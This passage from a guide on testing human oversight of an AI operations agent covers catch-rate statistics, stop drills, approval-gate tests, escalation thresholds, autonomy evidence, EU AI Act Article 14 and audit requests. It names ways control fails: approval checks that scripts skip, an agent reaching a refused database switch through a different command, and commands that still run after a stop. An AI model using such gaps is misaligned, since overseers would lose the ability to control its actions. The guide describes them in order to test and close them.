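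Suppose the engineers refuse 24 of 30 planted errors. The measured catch rate is 80%, but with so few cases the true rate could be quite different. The Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples, gives the plausible range as

(*m* + *z*² ÷ 2*n* ± *z* × √(*m*(1 − *m*) ÷ *n* + *z*² ÷ 4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*² ÷ *n*).

Here *m* is the measured rate, *n* is the number of planted errors, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *m* = 0.8 and *n* = 30, the range is roughly 63% to 90%, which just supports the shop's assumption of 60% but wouldn't support 70%. With 96 of 120 planted errors caught, the range narrows to 72% to 86%.

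Small samples also make a decline hard to detect. If the engineers catch 18 of the next 30 errors, the measured rate falls from 80% to 60%, but the difference could be due to chance. The real uncertainty is somewhat larger than the formula gives, because the 30 judgments come from five engineers judging six errors each and so are not fully independent. Six errors per engineer are also far too few to rank the engineers.

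If the engineers answer 500 requests a month and one in 50 is a planted error, collecting 30 planted errors takes three months. Planting more would give an answer sooner but would make mistakes unrealistically common. Database switches are too rare to test this way, so the shop has to test them on simulated failures.

### Practise stopping the agent

For a stop drill, the shop can have a test agent repeatedly restart a spare server, then raise the usual alert and let the engineer on duty respond. The shop times the drill until the agent's last command has run, because commands already sent may still run after the engineer presses the stop button.

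Some drills have to take place at night and on public holidays, such as the one when Citigroup's mistaken order went out. A daytime drill can't reveal that the third person on the night list has an expired password. The engineer should also use their normal account, since an administrator's account may have permissions that theirs lacks.

The shop should also break parts of the approval gate on purpose, using copies of its servers. Jarmak built a queue that was supposed to hold certain actions until a person approved them. An audit found that some scripts skipped the check when a component was missing, so actions could go ahead without approval. To test the database gate, the shop could switch off the approval service, send an expired approval, and have the agent try a different command with the same effect. The database should remain unchanged each time.

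Drills are more useful for finding faults than for proving there are none. A stop mechanism that fails about one time in four could still pass ten drills in a row.

### Replay near misses

A near miss is a mistake that did little harm because someone caught it or the shop was lucky. Suppose the agent blocks traffic during a sale, and an engineer who happens to be watching lifts the block after one minute. The shop loses five orders. If nobody had been watching, the block could have lasted 20 minutes and the shop could have lost 100 orders.

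The shop can replay this case by showing the original graphs to an engineer who doesn't know what happened, under the original time limit. It can also repeat the incident on test servers without the lucky engineer, to see whether the call list and the limit on blocked customers would have contained it. As in training, the replays should include correct blocks as well as mistaken ones.

### Compare rules for when the agent should ask

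The shop also needs to test its rule for deciding which cases reach an engineer. It can use READY, the 2026 method that Chatrath and colleagues tried on patient records. Their rule sent an answer to a person whenever the agent's stated confidence fell below a threshold. The method uses half of the cases to choose the threshold, and the rule has to beat the target reliability by a margin on those cases. It then tests the rule on the other half, where the rule passes only if the lower 95% confidence bound for its reliability reaches the target.

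The method calculates the reliability of the agent and its reviewers together:

reliability = share accepted × accuracy on accepted cases + share escalated × reviewers' accuracy on escalated cases.

A threshold that only just meets its target on the cases used to choose it will often fail on new ones. In the test on patient records, each half had 375 cases and the margin was five percentage points. Across all the targets tried, 95% of rules passed with the margin and 46% without it.

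The next table gives the results for three AI systems with a target of 76%.

| System | Cases escalated | Estimated reliability | Lower bound | Lowest reviewer accuracy at which the rule passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | 80.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | None |

These reliability figures assume that clinicians get 90% of the escalated cases right. Chatrath and colleagues didn't measure this, and they warn that escalated cases may be harder than average because they aren't selected at random. If clinicians got only 75% right, Sonnet 5 would still pass but GPT-5.4 would not. GLM-5.2 would fail even with perfect reviewers, because it escalates so few cases.

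The same problem affects the shop's plan to have the agent ask only about the riskiest fifth of database switches, 21% of which are wrong. The estimated cost of $6,560 per switch was based on engineers catching 60% of the wrong ones. If these cases are harder and the engineers catch only 40%, the cost rises to $8,240. That is still less than the $10,000 cost of never asking, but if the catch rate falls below 19%, asking costs more than it saves. The shop should measure the catch rate on the kinds of requests the agent escalates.

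A test of the oversight also has to include some of the actions that the agent took without asking, or it will miss the mistakes that the rule failed to escalate. Jarmak recommends including cases where the check is most likely to fail, then adjusting the results to match the normal mix of work.

The test on patient records covered only answers the agent had finished before anyone reviewed them. A reviewer's delay can change what happens to a failing database, so the shop can't test that rule on saved answers alone. It has to run the whole process on simulated failures.

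### What record justifies more autonomy?

An agent should earn more freedom for one kind of action at a time. Hundreds of successful restarts are no evidence that it can safely delete backups. Jarmak discusses a practitioner's suggestion to loosen control once people approve about 95% of the agent's proposals unchanged, but notes that no measurement supports that figure. An inattentive reviewer who approves nearly everything would also meet that threshold.

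The shop can instead start from the highest error rate at which the looser control would still be worthwhile. If it checks *n* proposals and finds no mistakes, it can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. This gives

proposals needed = 3 ÷ highest acceptable error rate.

For the database switch, whose break-even rate is 6.7%, this gives the 45 proposals mentioned earlier. If the shop finds one mistake, it needs about 70 proposals in total. An action with an acceptable error rate of 0.1% would need 3,000 correct proposals, far more database switches than the shop will ever see. Jarmak concludes that in such cases even a perfect local record can't justify more autonomy. The shop has to keep the approval gate or find a way to make mistakes recoverable.

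The proposals must include difficult cases as well as easy ones, and the shop must wait long enough to discover mistakes, since a deleted backup can go unnoticed for months. The engineers should also be able to predict what the agent could affect with its new freedom and explain how they would undo those effects.

If the record is good enough, the shop should loosen control by one small step. For example, it could let the agent switch without asking when the standby copy is up to three minutes behind instead of two. An engineer should check every switch in the new range afterwards.

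### When to tighten control or grade again

Tightening control should take less evidence than loosening it. If one seriously wrong switch gets through, the shop should lower the limit while it investigates, because waiting for statistical certainty could let several more through. It should also respond if any of the six measures stays bad for two weeks. If an engineer is already at their load ceiling, slowing the agent or removing a permission would be safer than sending them more requests, which could make their reviews worse.

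Some changes make the old measurements unreliable even if nothing has gone wrong yet:

| What changed | What it may affect | What the shop should do |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's model or instructions | How often it is wrong, and how it writes requests | Repeat the tests and start a new record |
| The agent's tools or permissions | How much harm it can do, and whether the shop can undo it | Grade the new actions and repeat the tests |
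| The speed or number of agents | Requests per hour, and damage before a stop | Recalculate load ceilings and automatic stops |
| The decision window | Whether a review still fits | Choose the form of control again and reset the timers |
| The reviewers or their shifts | Catch rate and response time | Plant errors and run drills with the new team |
| Only the costs or the target | Which rule is best | Recalculate from existing results |

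Chatrath and colleagues make the distinction in the last row. An organisation can reuse saved results when only its assumptions have changed, but it has to run the agent again after a material change to the agent, its tools, its environment or the cases it handles.

The shop can test a new model without giving it control by letting the old version keep working while the new one only records what it would have done. Limits should also have a review date so that they don't become outdated, like the price threshold that Citigroup raised during the pandemic and never checked again.

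### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act sets rules for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Such systems include those for certain listed uses, such as remote biometric identification, and safety components of some regulated products. The shop's agent probably doesn't qualify, but the rules are still a useful comparison.

According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

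- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use its output, or override or reverse it
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.

For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and border control. Article 14 sets no minimum review time or error-detection rate. Article 26 requires organisations using high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

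These rules don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market before those dates are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

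The Digital Omnibus on AI took effect on 27 July 2026 and left the wording of Article 14 of the AI Act unchanged. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls it the first formal set of amendments to the Act.

Technical standards may eventually make the requirements more precise. The European Parliament's *AI Act*, a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems has been published, and that it concerns quality management. Until the others appear, organisations will largely have to decide for themselves what counts as enough time.

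### What an auditor could ask for

An auditor who wants proof that reviewers have enough time needs more than a policy that names them. Jarmak cites a comparison of 41 government policies on human oversight with research on how people use computers, which found that people generally couldn't do what the policies asked of them. The auditor could ask the shop for:

- the arrival, opening, decision and deadline times of every request, including those that nobody answered
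- the measured catch rate at different review times, with the number of planted errors
- the busiest hours of the past few months, next to the staff rota and each engineer's load ceiling
- the server logs from stop drills, including failed ones
- evidence that refused actions didn't run by another route
- the date and reason for each change in the agent's autonomy.

Logged response times have to be interpreted alongside catch rates. Suppose an engineer has until 02:25 to approve or reject a database switch. The request arrives at 02:20, and the engineer opens it at 02:24 and approves it 20 seconds later. The answer is on time, but the shop's test found that engineers catch only 40% of wrong switches even with 30 seconds. The log would therefore be evidence that this engineer did not have enough time.

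The auditor should choose which requests to examine, including some made at night and some made when many arrived at once. They could also interview the engineers and compare their answers with the logs. An engineer may believe that pressing "Deny" stops every attempt to switch the database, without knowing that the agent can try another command.
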